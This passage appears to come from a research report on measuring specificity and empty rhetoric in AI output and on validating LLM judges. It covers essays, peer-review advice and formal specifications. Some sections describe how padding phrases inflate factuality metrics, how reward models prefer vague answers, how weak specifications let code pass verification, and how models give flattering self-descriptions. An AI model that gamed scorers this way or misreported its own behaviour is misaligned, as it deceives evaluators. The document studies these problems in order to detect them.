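A judge can agree with the majority even when individuals hardly agree with each other. Suppose 60% of people would call any given answer in one half of a sample empty, and 40% would say so of any given answer in the other half. Two people chosen at random would agree on 52% of the answers, a kappa of only 0.04. But a panel of 101 people would vote for the label most people favor about 98% of the time. A judge that always chose that label would match about 98% of the panel's verdicts but only 60% of individual opinions.

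Pooling judgments improves agreement whether the panel is made up of people or language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agreed better with the majority of three people than with individuals. A majority vote among models also agreed better with individual people than the average single model did.

It is therefore misleading to compare a judge's agreement with a majority to the agreement between individuals, especially on disputed items. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, even a coin flip will match one of them. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with a real judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, which decided whether one sentence followed from another. Over the whole dataset, its alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among people. On the most disputed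 items, the judge seemed far better than people, with an alpha of 0.37 compared with their 0.04. On items where all the people agreed, its alpha was only 0.83.

A fairer test is to hold out one person at a time and measure how well that person agrees with the pooled ratings of the rest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for judges of software text. One task was to rate how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a change. On the disputed half of the notes, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled human rating, compared with 0.40 among individuals. The held-out person had an alpha of 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant. Ten ratings per answer would be enough to run the same test on BullshitEval, which would show whether a kappa of 0.41 for empty rhetoric is better or worse than another person would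 achieve.

### Perfect agreement on clear cases

In the *Machine Bullshit* study, whenever at least 80% of the people agreed on a label, the judge agreed with them. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't make frequent, obvious mistakes, but its strength depends heavily on the number of clear cases. If a category had ten, a judge that is wrong about roughly a quarter of such cases would still have a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

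The result also leaves out borderline answers, which decide most comparisons between competent writers, and it may not carry over to finer scales. A study by He and colleagues tested five newer judging systems, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on code summaries that had each received the same score from three people on a scale of 1 to 5. The systems' agreement with those scores on how well the summaries covered the code, measured by alpha, was only 0.52 to 0.68.

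### Choosing the people

People can agree closely with one another and still be rating the wrong quality. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

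An agreement statistic alone would not have shown that the crowdworkers' ratings would be useless for ranking the 16 systems. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not guessing. But their ratings depended partly on which article a summary described and hardly at all on which system had written it.

Narayanan does not establish which group was right or why they differed. The experts also rated the summaries twice, and saw each other's scores before the second round. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, so an evaluator should calculate agreement before any discussion.

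### Raising a score with empty phrases

Agreement on ordinary text doesn't show how a score responds to text written to exploit it. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six programs that score how well a source document supports a summary. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary was consistent with the document.

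For four of the six programs, adding these phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. Submitting a phrase with no summary raised the score by more than 0.2. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, the program MiniCheck scored the claim that water has "structural memory" at 0.005. Adding the unfinished sentence "The document discusses" raised the score to 0.49, and the fragment alone scored 0.98.

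These programs measure support rather than specificity, but the finding is relevant to Core and DecMetrics, which also depend on small models trained to compare sentences. The sixth program, which simply prompted GPT-4o-mini for a score, was much harder to fool, but it relied on information from its training. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

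### Vague answers that look thorough

Judges may also reward vagueness itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to research questions so that they touched on many topics without explaining any. GPT-4o then rewrote each vague version to go deeper into one point at roughly the same length. Comparing the two rewrites is better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any quirks GPT-4o introduces should affect both.

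Reward models, which supply the scores for preference training, scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. LLM judges also picked vague answers more often than people did. Training the reward models further on examples where the vague answer was ranked lower reduced their disagreement with people by about 23 percentage points.

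Formatting may explain part of the models' preference for vague answers. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a list of headed points and the specific one is continuous prose. When they tested formatting separately, the models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time. In addition, the human raters for the vagueness pairs were three of the paper's authors. The models were asked to choose the better answer, and asking them how much each claim rules out might produce less bias. An evaluator can check this by testing the actual scoring prompt on pairs of vague and specific answers in the same format.

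### What a second judge adds

Running a second judge from another model family can reveal one model's quirks, but the two will share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another to nine models from seven families. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

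n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This gives 2.2 for nine judges and 1.4 for two. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

Shared errors can also distort a ranking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistake.

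Agreement between judges therefore can't replace agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges scoring the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning had an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three people. Yet each judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The people rated nearly everything highly, which would weaken any correlation, but the judges' agreement was still a poor guide to human opinion. Disagreement between judges is more useful because it identifies claims that a person should look at.

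### Calculating intervals over texts

Claims from one text tend to have similar scores because they share a writer, a topic and often a level of detail. An interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. The formula for judges has a counterpart for claims:

effective number of claims = N / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

The effective number of independent claims is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of claims, m is the number from each text, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of claims from the same text. Suppose an evaluator scores 600 claims, 15 from each of 40 texts, and ρ is 0.3. The average score is then only as precise as one from 115 independent claims, and its confidence interval should be 2.3 times as wide as one that treats all 600 as independent. Scoring five claims from each of 120 texts would raise the effective number to 273 with the same total number of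 claims.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for the similarity between claims from the same text. Another method is a bootstrap over texts. A program draws texts at random with replacement, keeps all the claims from each text it draws, and recalculates the result. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If several writers answered the same prompts, the program should draw prompts instead and keep every answer to each one.

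Standard errors can be unreliable when samples are small. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. With only 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it uses a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups.

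### A validation routine

The following routine needs two people, two judges and about 60 texts of the kind the evaluator plans to compare. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. **Double-rate a sample.** Pick five claims at random from each text. Both people rate all 300 without seeing each other's scores or the judge's. Calculate alpha separately for specificity, checkability and concreteness. If it is low, discuss the disagreements, revise the instructions and test them on new claims.
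2. **Compare the judge with each person.** Put the judge's alpha with each person beside the alpha between the two people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports both kinds of figure. Each of five experts agreed with the LLM judges at a kappa of 0.66 to 0.88, and pairs of experts agreed with each other at 0.62 to 0.91.
3. **Plant changes.** Take 50 specific claims, each from a different text, and write the four rewrites shown below. Have the judge score every version separately and in random order.
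4. **Run the second judge.** Give it the same claims and rewrites, and have a person review the claims on which the judges differ by two points or more.
5. **Calculate intervals.** Use a bootstrap over texts for every alpha and average.

| Version | Example | Effect on the specificity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The library opened on 6 June 1912 with exactly 2,000 books. | |
| Vaguer, same length | The library opened early in the last century with many books. | Should fall |
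| Vaguer and longer | At some point in the early part of the last century, the library opened its doors with a large number of books. | Should fall equally |
| Style only | With exactly 2,000 books, the library opened on 6 June 1912. | Should not change |
| Padding | It is worth noting that the library opened on 6 June 1912 with exactly 2,000 books. | Should not change |

The style-only and padded versions serve the same purpose as the sham edits in Lit2Test. If making a claim vaguer lowers its score by an average of 1.2 points and changing its style lowers it by 0.3, only 0.9 points of the drop come from the lost content. The evaluator should also count how often the original scores higher than a vaguer version of the same length. A judge that gets 45 of 50 pairs right is right 90% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If it does much worse when the vague versions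 are longer, it is probably rewarding length.

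## How the scores behave in essays and advice

Essays and advice mostly split into four kinds of claim: hedged generalizations, value judgments, definitions, and instructions whose benefit the writer only implies. Suppose a chatbot writes this about managing people who work from home:

> Remote work can bring real benefits, but it also poses challenges. Flexibility matters more than tradition. Good managers trust their teams. Hold regular check-ins with your staff.

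| Claim | Kind | Specificity | Checkability | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work can bring real benefits, but it also poses challenges. | Hedged generalization | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flexibility matters more than tradition [in organizing work]. | Value judgment | 3 | Blank | 1 |
| Good managers trust their teams. | Definition or generalization | 1 or 3 | Blank or 3 | 2 |
| Holding regular check-ins with staff [improves a remote team's work]. | Instruction | 3 | 3 | 3 |

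No claim here scores above 3. The writer is addressing all managers, so each claim has to fit many workplaces, and words such as "can" and "regular" make it fit even more.

Two careful raters could also disagree about this passage without either making a mistake. If "good" partly means "trusting", the third sentence is a definition and rules out nothing about managers. If it means "getting good results", a survey could show that the sentence is false. The fourth claim's score depends on which benefit the evaluator writes in the brackets. When nearly all scores lie between 1 and 3, a one-point disagreement covers half the range in use, and raters will often match by chance, which lowers kappa.

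### Specificity in student essays

General claims were already getting low scores before chatbots. Carlile, Gurrapadi and colleagues (2018), in *Give Me More Feedback*, studied 102 essays from an online forum where students practise persuasive writing for tests. Earlier researchers had divided each essay into a tree, with the writer's overall position (the major claim) at the top, claims supporting or attacking it below, and premises below those. Two native English speakers then scored the specificity of every part from 1 to 5. Both scored 30 of the essays, and they split the rest.

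| Part of the essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major claims | 0 | 73 | 72 | 32 | 8 | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| Claims | 80 | 259 | 155 | 59 | 14 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Premises | 64 | 134 | 238 | 173 | 98 | 3.2 | 0.69 |

About 60% of the claims scored 1 or 2, compared with 28% of the premises. This is partly because essay writers make a general point and then support it with something more definite. A low-scoring claim is less worrying if the premises supporting it score well, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately.

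However, the raters used different scales for claims and premises, and neither scale measures how much a statement rules out. A claim scored well if it summarized its supporting points and included a qualifier about how far it held. A premise scored well if it gave figures, a historical example or an explanation. One essay's major claim, about elementary and university education, was that "government is supposed to offer sufficient financial support for both". It scored 2 because it had no qualifier and did not summarize the argument. It would also score low on how much it rules out, because almost nobody argues for insufficient support.

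The scale for premises sensibly gives 2 to a premise with hedge words and no example or explanation, but allows 4 for one that states when or how far it holds. For example, "Exercise may help some people sleep" would get 2, while "exercise helps people sleep if they do it before the evening" could get 4.

Carlile and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on claims to the difficulty of judging how well a claim summarizes its argument. The bunching of scores may also have contributed. Two raters who assigned scores at random in the proportions shown in the table would match on about 31% of claims and 24% of premises.

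More specific arguments also tended to score higher on persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.57. The same people scored both qualities, so a good general impression of an argument could have raised both scores. But statistics and real examples were also associated with higher persuasiveness, and common knowledge with lower. Of the 707 premises, 493 were common knowledge and only 15 were statistics.

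### Arguments at different lengths

The number of arguments a language model writes affects what it argues. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* had ten small models write exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about everyday dilemmas and survey questions, starting with the values they considered most important. The order of values in the 5-argument answers only weakly matched the order in the longer answers. The 10- and 20-argument answers matched each other more closely, especially on the dilemmas.

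On the dilemmas, most models wrote less specific arguments, meaning ones with shorter chains of support, for the values they preferred. One model, for example, ranked respect and trust well above avoiding conflict. When it argued for not confronting a friend who kept taking food and belongings, it added counterarguments based on respect and trust. These lengthened the chain and raised the argument's score, even though they partly undermined the argument. An evaluator can avoid this error by scoring each counterargument as a separate claim. The link between preference and specificity was weaker on the survey questions and not statistically significant.

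Training on human preferences or instructions also had no consistent effect on specificity. It made two of the model families more specific on both the survey questions and the dilemmas. Two others became more specific on most values in the survey questions but less specific on most values in the dilemmas. Comparing how specifically two models argue therefore requires the same questions and the same number of arguments for each, and the result may not hold for other questions.

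### What editors call slop

Many readers now call empty machine-written text "slop". Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the word, and reduced their answers to seven categories:

- **Usefulness of the information:** density (how much substance there is for the length) and relevance.
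- **Quality of the information:** factuality and bias.
- **Style:** structure (repetition and templates), coherence and tone.

The researchers first treated vagueness as a separate category but later merged it with density, which is therefore the category closest to this report's specificity score.

Three professional copy editors read news articles, some written by people and some by language models, and short answers to search queries. The editors first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted the passages that had one of the seven faults. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with the other's. But they barely agreed on which texts were slop, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

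Agreement on density is harder to judge because kappa was only 0.17 but Gwet's AC1 was 0.55. AC1 also corrects for chance, but it is less affected when one label is much more common. Shaib and colleagues consider AC1 more reliable here because the editors used the labels at different rates. On the overall verdict, even AC1 was only 0.07 to 0.21.

All seven faults made a verdict of slop more likely. The strongest predictors were relevance (0.06), density (0.05) and tone (0.05), but these coefficients are too close for the order to mean much. The kind of text mattered more. In news articles, which averaged 871 words, the significant predictors were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In the answers, which averaged 55 words, factual and structural errors were the strongest predictors. Readers may tolerate a vague sentence in a short answer more easily than a full page of vague writing.

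Three language models, including GPT-5, also judged the texts. Their kappas with the editors were all close to 0, but so were the editors' kappas with each other. The models called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about 35% slop, which is a clearer problem than the low kappas. When GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time, it was much better at identifying the articles that had it, though it still highlighted different passages than the editors did. This supports asking a judge narrow questions about single claims rather than whether a text is empty.

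### Peer review as a test of advice

Reviewers of scientific papers usually list their criticisms one by one and address them to authors who can act on them, which makes peer review a convenient place to study advice. In *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) collected 1,430 comments from reviews for machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Three people rated each comment from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 comments rated by GPT-4o, and compared its ratings with the human ratings.

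| Quality | What it measures | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | How concrete the suggested changes are | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Grounding and specificity | Whether the comment identifies a part of the paper and what is wrong with it | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Verifiability | How well the reviewer supports any claims | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness to the authors | 0.51 | 0.47 |

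These are quadratic-weighted kappas, in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Both columns average over individual people, so they are comparable. The trained model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other on grounding, but clearly less on verifiability.

Raters agreed most on actionability, though far from perfectly. Two raters gave "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained" a high score and one gave it a low score. The comment implies what the authors should do, and the raters disagreed about whether that was enough. For grounding, they disagreed about vague references, as in "The method is only tested on two datasets". Some thought the authors would know which part of the paper this meant. For verifiability, raters first had to decide whether a comment contained a claim, and they often disagreed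 about whether a borderline comment stated a fact or an opinion.

"Verifiability" here measures the reasons a reviewer gives for a comment, which is different from checkability. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the trained model receives the comment but not the paper, so a comment could score well by giving excellent reasons for adding an experiment that the paper already contains. *ActReview* (2026) describes a way to catch this. Two people familiar with machine-learning reviews rated whether a weakness was present in the paper and, separately, whether the proposed solution was sound. Their weighted kappas were 0.74 and 0.68, higher than any in the table above. The scale had only three points and the sample was different, but the result suggests that experts can agree about whether advice is right at least as well as they agree about whether it is specific.

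### Comparing human and model reviews

Sadallah and colleagues also compared one human review with one GPT-4 review for each of 20 papers. Their trained model and the study's first author both rated the comments.

| Quality | Trained model: human reviews | Trained model: GPT-4 reviews | Person: human reviews | Person: GPT-4 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 2.34 | 1.89 | 3.15 | 2.91 |
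| Grounding and specificity | 2.92 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 2.91 |
| Verifiability | 2.14 | 1.66 | 3.30 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness | 2.81 | 2.96 | 3.16 | 2.98 |

The trained model gave the human reviews significantly higher scores on the first three qualities. The person also preferred the human reviews, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The human comments averaged 42.6 words and GPT-4's 26.4. This could explain part of the gap, since Yeomans found that length was the best simple predictor of how concrete advice seemed. The significance tests also treated comments from the same review as independent, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

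The two raters also used the scale differently. The person scored the same human-written comments 0.81 points higher for actionability than the trained model did, almost twice the gap the model found between human and GPT-4 comments. Evaluators should therefore never compare one text's scores from a person with another's from a model.

Some newer models now outscore human reviewers on grounding and verifiability. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) split human and machine reviews into single opinions, sorted them into 23 categories, and had GPT-5-Mini score each category from 1 to 5. Human reviews averaged 3.75 for grounding and 2.38 for verifiability. GPT-5.2 scored 4.67 and 3.16, while the older Llama-3.3-70B scored 3.12 and 1.60. GPT-5-Mini may have favoured GPT-5.2 because they are from the same family, but Gemini-3-Pro, from another company, also beat the human reviews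 on both qualities.

Deng and colleagues scored a category only when both the human and the machine reviews had comments in it, and they measured coverage separately. A model therefore didn't lose marks for raising a kind of point the human reviewers had left out.

### What later researchers did with the trained rater

The model trained by Sadallah and colleagues has become a standard tool. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses it as one of three judges of machine-written reviews. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reviews from several years of major AI conferences and cites its kappas of 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding. Those kappas come from the original comments, so they don't show how well the model works on other years or on reviews in a different format.

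The conference reviews scored about 2.5 for actionability and 3 for grounding on average, so even experts' advice about a specific paper scored near or below the middle of the scale. Kuznetsov and colleagues combined these two scores with four other measures, such as length and the number of explicit references to the paper, and found no consistent decline in the typical review. The combined score correlated at about 0.5 to 0.8 with human ratings of overall quality. The lowest score, 0, went to a review that contained only a promise to add the review the next day.

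Another way to measure advice is to see what its recipients do. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 75,542 individual criticisms with replies from the authors who received them. GPT-5 sorted the replies into five groups, from a revision already made to a reply that avoided the point, and its labels matched human labels 89% of the time. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what sounds actionable. However, authors may readily correct a spelling mistake but resist a request for an expensive experiment, so the measure rewards easy advice as well as clear advice.

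### The Barnum effect

People are poor judges of whether a text is really about them. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students a personality test. A week later, he gave them all the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, and presented them as a personal description based on each student's answers. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." The students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Psychologists later called this the Barnum effect.

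Such a description scores low on the information measure inf. A statement that is true of 95% of people carries 0.07 bits. Thirteen independent statements of this kind would all be true of about 51% of people and would together carry 0.96 bits, slightly less than the result of one coin toss. The students were right that the statements fitted them, but they overlooked how many other people the statements also fitted.

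An evaluator can turn this into a test of advice by swapping the recipient:

1. Collect requests from several people in the same broad situation, such as five people starting new jobs.
2. Get advice for each person.
3. Remove names and any details that the advice only repeats from the request.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know who received which advice to mark every person it would suit.

Advice that suits m of the k people scores log₂(k / m) bits. When k is 5, "Build strong relationships with your colleagues" suits all five people and scores 0. If one of them is a nurse joining a night shift, "Ask the day nurses which details are most often missing from the night notes" suits only the nurse and scores 2.32.

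Step 3 matters because a chatbot can easily write "As a nurse on the night shift, you should build strong relationships." Mentioning the job makes the advice look personal, but it is still generic. The people in the sample should also be fairly similar, because almost any advice to the nurse would pass if the others were a retired farmer and a child choosing a pet.

Someone other than the recipient should rate the text, because the recipient may be satisfied with statements vague enough to fit anyone, as Forer's students were. In the shopping simulation from *Machine Bullshit*, user satisfaction rose along with empty rhetoric.

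The same test works on peer review if the evaluator swaps in a different paper. Sadallah and colleagues give the example comment "The points raised in Section 5 would benefit from more in-depth analysis". It names a section, but a reviewer could write it about almost any paper with a Section 5.

However, advice can fail the swap test and still be good. "Ask your manager in the first week which two results matter most by day 90" suits nearly everyone with a new job and a manager. It scores close to 0 for fitting the recipient but 5 for concreteness, and an employee who had not thought of it would learn something. The swap test measures whether advice is tailored, not whether it has content. To distinguish generic advice from empty advice, the evaluator can ask whether any sensible adviser would recommend something else. Some would tell a new employee to spend the first week observing quietly,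 so the advice to ask the manager has content. "Build strong relationships" is empty because no sensible adviser would recommend weak ones.

### Models' descriptions of themselves

Blandfort and Pawar reported a similar test on language models in *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026). They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, one of which recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own behaviour in different situations, and to make the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

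| Whose behaviour the question was about | What the model saw | Correlation with the model's actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| Its own | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |

Replacing the model with an unnamed AI agent did not make the predictions worse. When Blandfort and Pawar averaged what the other models predicted about themselves, the result matched the target model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own prediction did. Averaging gives the group an advantage by removing some random error. But each model's answers also fitted the other models almost as well as the model itself, so the descriptions were generic in the same sense as Forer's.

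On tests of capability, the models had almost no individual differences to describe, because they mostly did worst on the same subjects. But in some of the tests where models acted as agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and the self-descriptions still missed it. The larger models in the study were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. Its estimates of its own harmful behaviour averaged about 15 percentage points lower than its estimates for AI agents in general.

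When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure, it predicted 0%. That prediction is specific and falsifiable, so it would score high on the scales in this report. But the model gave the same answer about AI assistants in general, and a claim-by-claim score would not have revealed that the prediction was generic. Any text that is supposed to describe or advise a particular recipient therefore needs a swap test as well.

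### When a low score is justified

The evidence may support only a hedged claim. If a few small trials disagree about whether magnesium helps people sleep, "magnesium may help some people sleep" is a better sentence than "magnesium adds 20 minutes of sleep a night", although it scores lower for specificity.

An evaluator can test a hedge by reversing backoff, making the claim more specific rather than vaguer and checking whether a trusted source supports the new version. The hedge is justified if no more specific version has support; otherwise, the writer left out something readers could have used. Goren and colleagues' method of writing a series of increasingly vague claims, starting with the most specific, could supply the versions to test.

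The evaluator can also check whether, across the whole text, the writer hedges uncertain claims more often than well-established ones. A writer who puts "may" in both "smoking may cause lung cancer" and "magnesium may help some people sleep" gives readers no way to tell which finding is well established. To measure this, the evaluator can take 20 well-established claims and 20 uncertain ones from the same writer and count how many are hedged. If the writer hedges 16 in each group, the hedges don't help readers judge the evidence, but they help a lot if the writer hedges only 2 of the well-established claims and 16 of the uncertain ones.

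Careful writers can often be specific about their uncertainty. The sentence "Three of the five trials found that magnesium helped, and none had more than 50 participants" makes no firm claim about magnesium, but it rules out a lot about the trials, and anyone with access to them could check it. A text that only uses "may" omits this information, even when the hedge is justified.

Conceptual essays need different treatment because many of them aren't meant to predict anything. No observation would refute a philosopher's claim that "a promise made under threat creates no obligation", so it gets a label instead of a checkability score. It can still score about 4 for specificity, because ruling out moral positions counts as well as ruling out predictions. By contrast, "promises are a complex part of human life" rules out no position that anyone holds.

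For such claims, the evaluator can replace the falsifying observation with a disputed case. The evaluator names a position that the claim contradicts, then describes a situation where the two lead to different verdicts. Suppose a kidnapper releases a hostage in return for a promise not to go to the police. The philosopher's view allows the hostage to break the promise freely. Someone who thinks every promise binds would say the hostage has at least some duty to keep it. If the evaluator makes an honest attempt and finds no such case for any claim in an essay, the essay's low scores probably do mean that it is empty.

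## How the scores behave in proofs and code

A statement in a formal language has exactly one meaning, so scoring it avoids much of the difficulty of scoring an essay. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Dafny is a programming language that tries to prove that a piece of code always does what the programmer has stated it should do.

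The claim "this proof establishes this theorem" scores 5 for checkability because anyone can download Lean for free and run the check. "This function turns [3,1,2] into [1,2,3]" also scores 5 because one test run shows whether it's true. Bad work scores just as high, since a broken proof is as easy to check as a sound one. Nearly every claim is at the top of the scale, so checkability hardly separates good work from bad.

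Claims about every possible input are a partial exception, because tests check only the inputs that someone tries. These claims need a proof, and if a program searches for one and fails, the claim may be false or the proof may be hard to find. Specificity is the more useful score for proofs and code, because either can be entirely correct and still rule out very little.

### Specifications that allow too much

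A specification is a formal statement of what code should do. Its precondition defines which inputs the code must handle, and its postcondition defines what must be true of the output. A program is verified if it provably meets its specification, so "verified" means little if the specification requires almost nothing.

Suppose a program should sort [3,1,2], and take the 27 three-item lists over the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as the possible outputs. Weighting them equally gives these scores:

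| Postcondition | Outputs left | Ruled out | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as the input | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In order | 10 | 17 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| A rearrangement of the input | 6 | 21 | 0.78 | 2.17 |
| In order and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | 26 | 0.96 | 4.75 |

A postcondition for sorting requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. A program that always returns [1,1,1] meets the first condition, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Only the two conditions together guarantee the right answer. They score 4.75 bits together, but their separate scores add up to only 3.60, so an evaluator should score a postcondition as a whole.

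The score depends on the reference class here too. "Same length" rules out nothing only because every list in the class has three items. If the class also contained the shorter lists over the same numbers, including the empty list, there would be 40 possible outputs, and "same length" would rule out 13 of them.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, classify specifications by how many outputs they allow for each valid input:

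| Label | Outputs allowed | Example for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Exactly one for every valid input | In order and a rearrangement of the input |
| Weak | More than one for some valid input | In order |
| Vacuous | No input is valid | The input must be longer than itself |
| Infeasible | None for some valid input | A rearrangement of the input with one extra item |

An infeasible specification is the formal version of a contradiction. It rules out every output, so it needs its own label to keep it from getting the top score.

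The definition of "strong" considers only valid inputs, so a sorting specification can be strong and still guarantee almost nothing if its precondition accepts only the list [1]. The evaluator should therefore also report how many of the intended inputs the precondition covers. A weak specification is not always a mistake. For example, "Return any item that appears in both lists" should allow several outputs.

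Silva and colleagues' tool shows that a specification is strong by calling the program twice with the same input and having Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that the two outputs are equal. It shows that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also meets it but gives a different output for some valid input.

One of the tested programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also meets this specification, which the benchmark had labelled strong.

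Silva and colleagues classified all 3,910 specifications in their dataset, 587 as strong and 3,323 as weak. This proportion doesn't show how common weak specifications are in ordinary software, because most of the dataset came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model was asked to write weak specifications as well as strong ones. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single program, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" (70.2%) were actually weak.

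People also mistake weak specifications for strong ones. In another benchmark, labeled by human annotators, Silva and colleagues found 19 weak specifications marked strong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example that expert reviewers had approved, a specification for a program that should return the items two lists share. It requires every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice. An empty result always passes, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared items.

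A strong specification can also describe the wrong task. In one of Silva and colleagues' cases, the specification allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the output the task description asked for. In Lahiri's view, only the user can finally judge whether a specification is correct.

### Mutation testing

Counting outputs works for a three-item list, but most programs have far too many possible outputs to count. Mutation testing instead uses a sample of altered programs, called mutants. A tool creates them by making small changes to a correct program, such as deleting a line or replacing "+" with "−". The specification "kills" a mutant that fails to meet it.

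mutation score = killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

This score is close to cont, the share of possibilities ruled out, with the mutants as the set of possibilities. Mutants resemble the mistakes programmers make, so ruling out absurd outputs does not raise the score.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) generated 118,458 mutants from 794 Dafny programs. The average program's specification killed 82% of its mutants. The researchers inspected 284 surviving mutants from 24 files by hand. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and the other 50 were unclear.

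Harmless mutants are the main problem with the score, because even a perfect specification can't kill them. If a sorting program swaps two neighbours when the left one is greater, for example, changing "greater" to "greater or equal" also makes it swap equal numbers, but the output is the same. A score of 90% might therefore mean that the specification is weak or that a tenth of the mutants were harmless.

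Silva and colleagues show that a strict threshold on the mutation score can be misleading. Their tool couldn't settle 340 specifications automatically, and it had a mutation score for 324 of them. When they counted a specification as strong only if it killed every mutant, the correlation with the correct labels was only 0.10. Harmless mutants kept 61 of the 72 strong specifications below 100%, while 21 weak ones reached it. These were the hardest cases, so the score probably works better on ordinary ones. Still, it is safer to use the score to compare specifications than to decide that one is complete.

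Running the surviving mutants removes much of the doubt about whether a specification is weak. If a surviving mutant gives a different output from the original program on a valid input, the specification is definitely weak. A mutant that replaces the whole program with one that returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list, is particularly useful for detecting empty specifications. In a sample of 491 programs, a search with every type of mutant exposed 404 weak specifications. Default-value mutants alone exposed 73% of those, though they made up only 0.6% of the mutants.

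### Postconditions from plain English

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) did an early study of whether language models could write strong specifications, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They gave GPT-4 and two other models, all now old, descriptions of 164 short Python tasks and asked for a postcondition for each. They counted a postcondition as correct if the right program passed it on every test. The postcondition "true" meets this standard, although it rules out nothing.

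They therefore also measured the share of wrong programs that a correct postcondition rejected. To get realistic mistakes, they had GPT-3.5 attempt each task hundreds of times and kept the distinct failures, a median of 55 per task. They asked GPT-4 either for a postcondition in general or for a simple one that covered a single aspect of the task.

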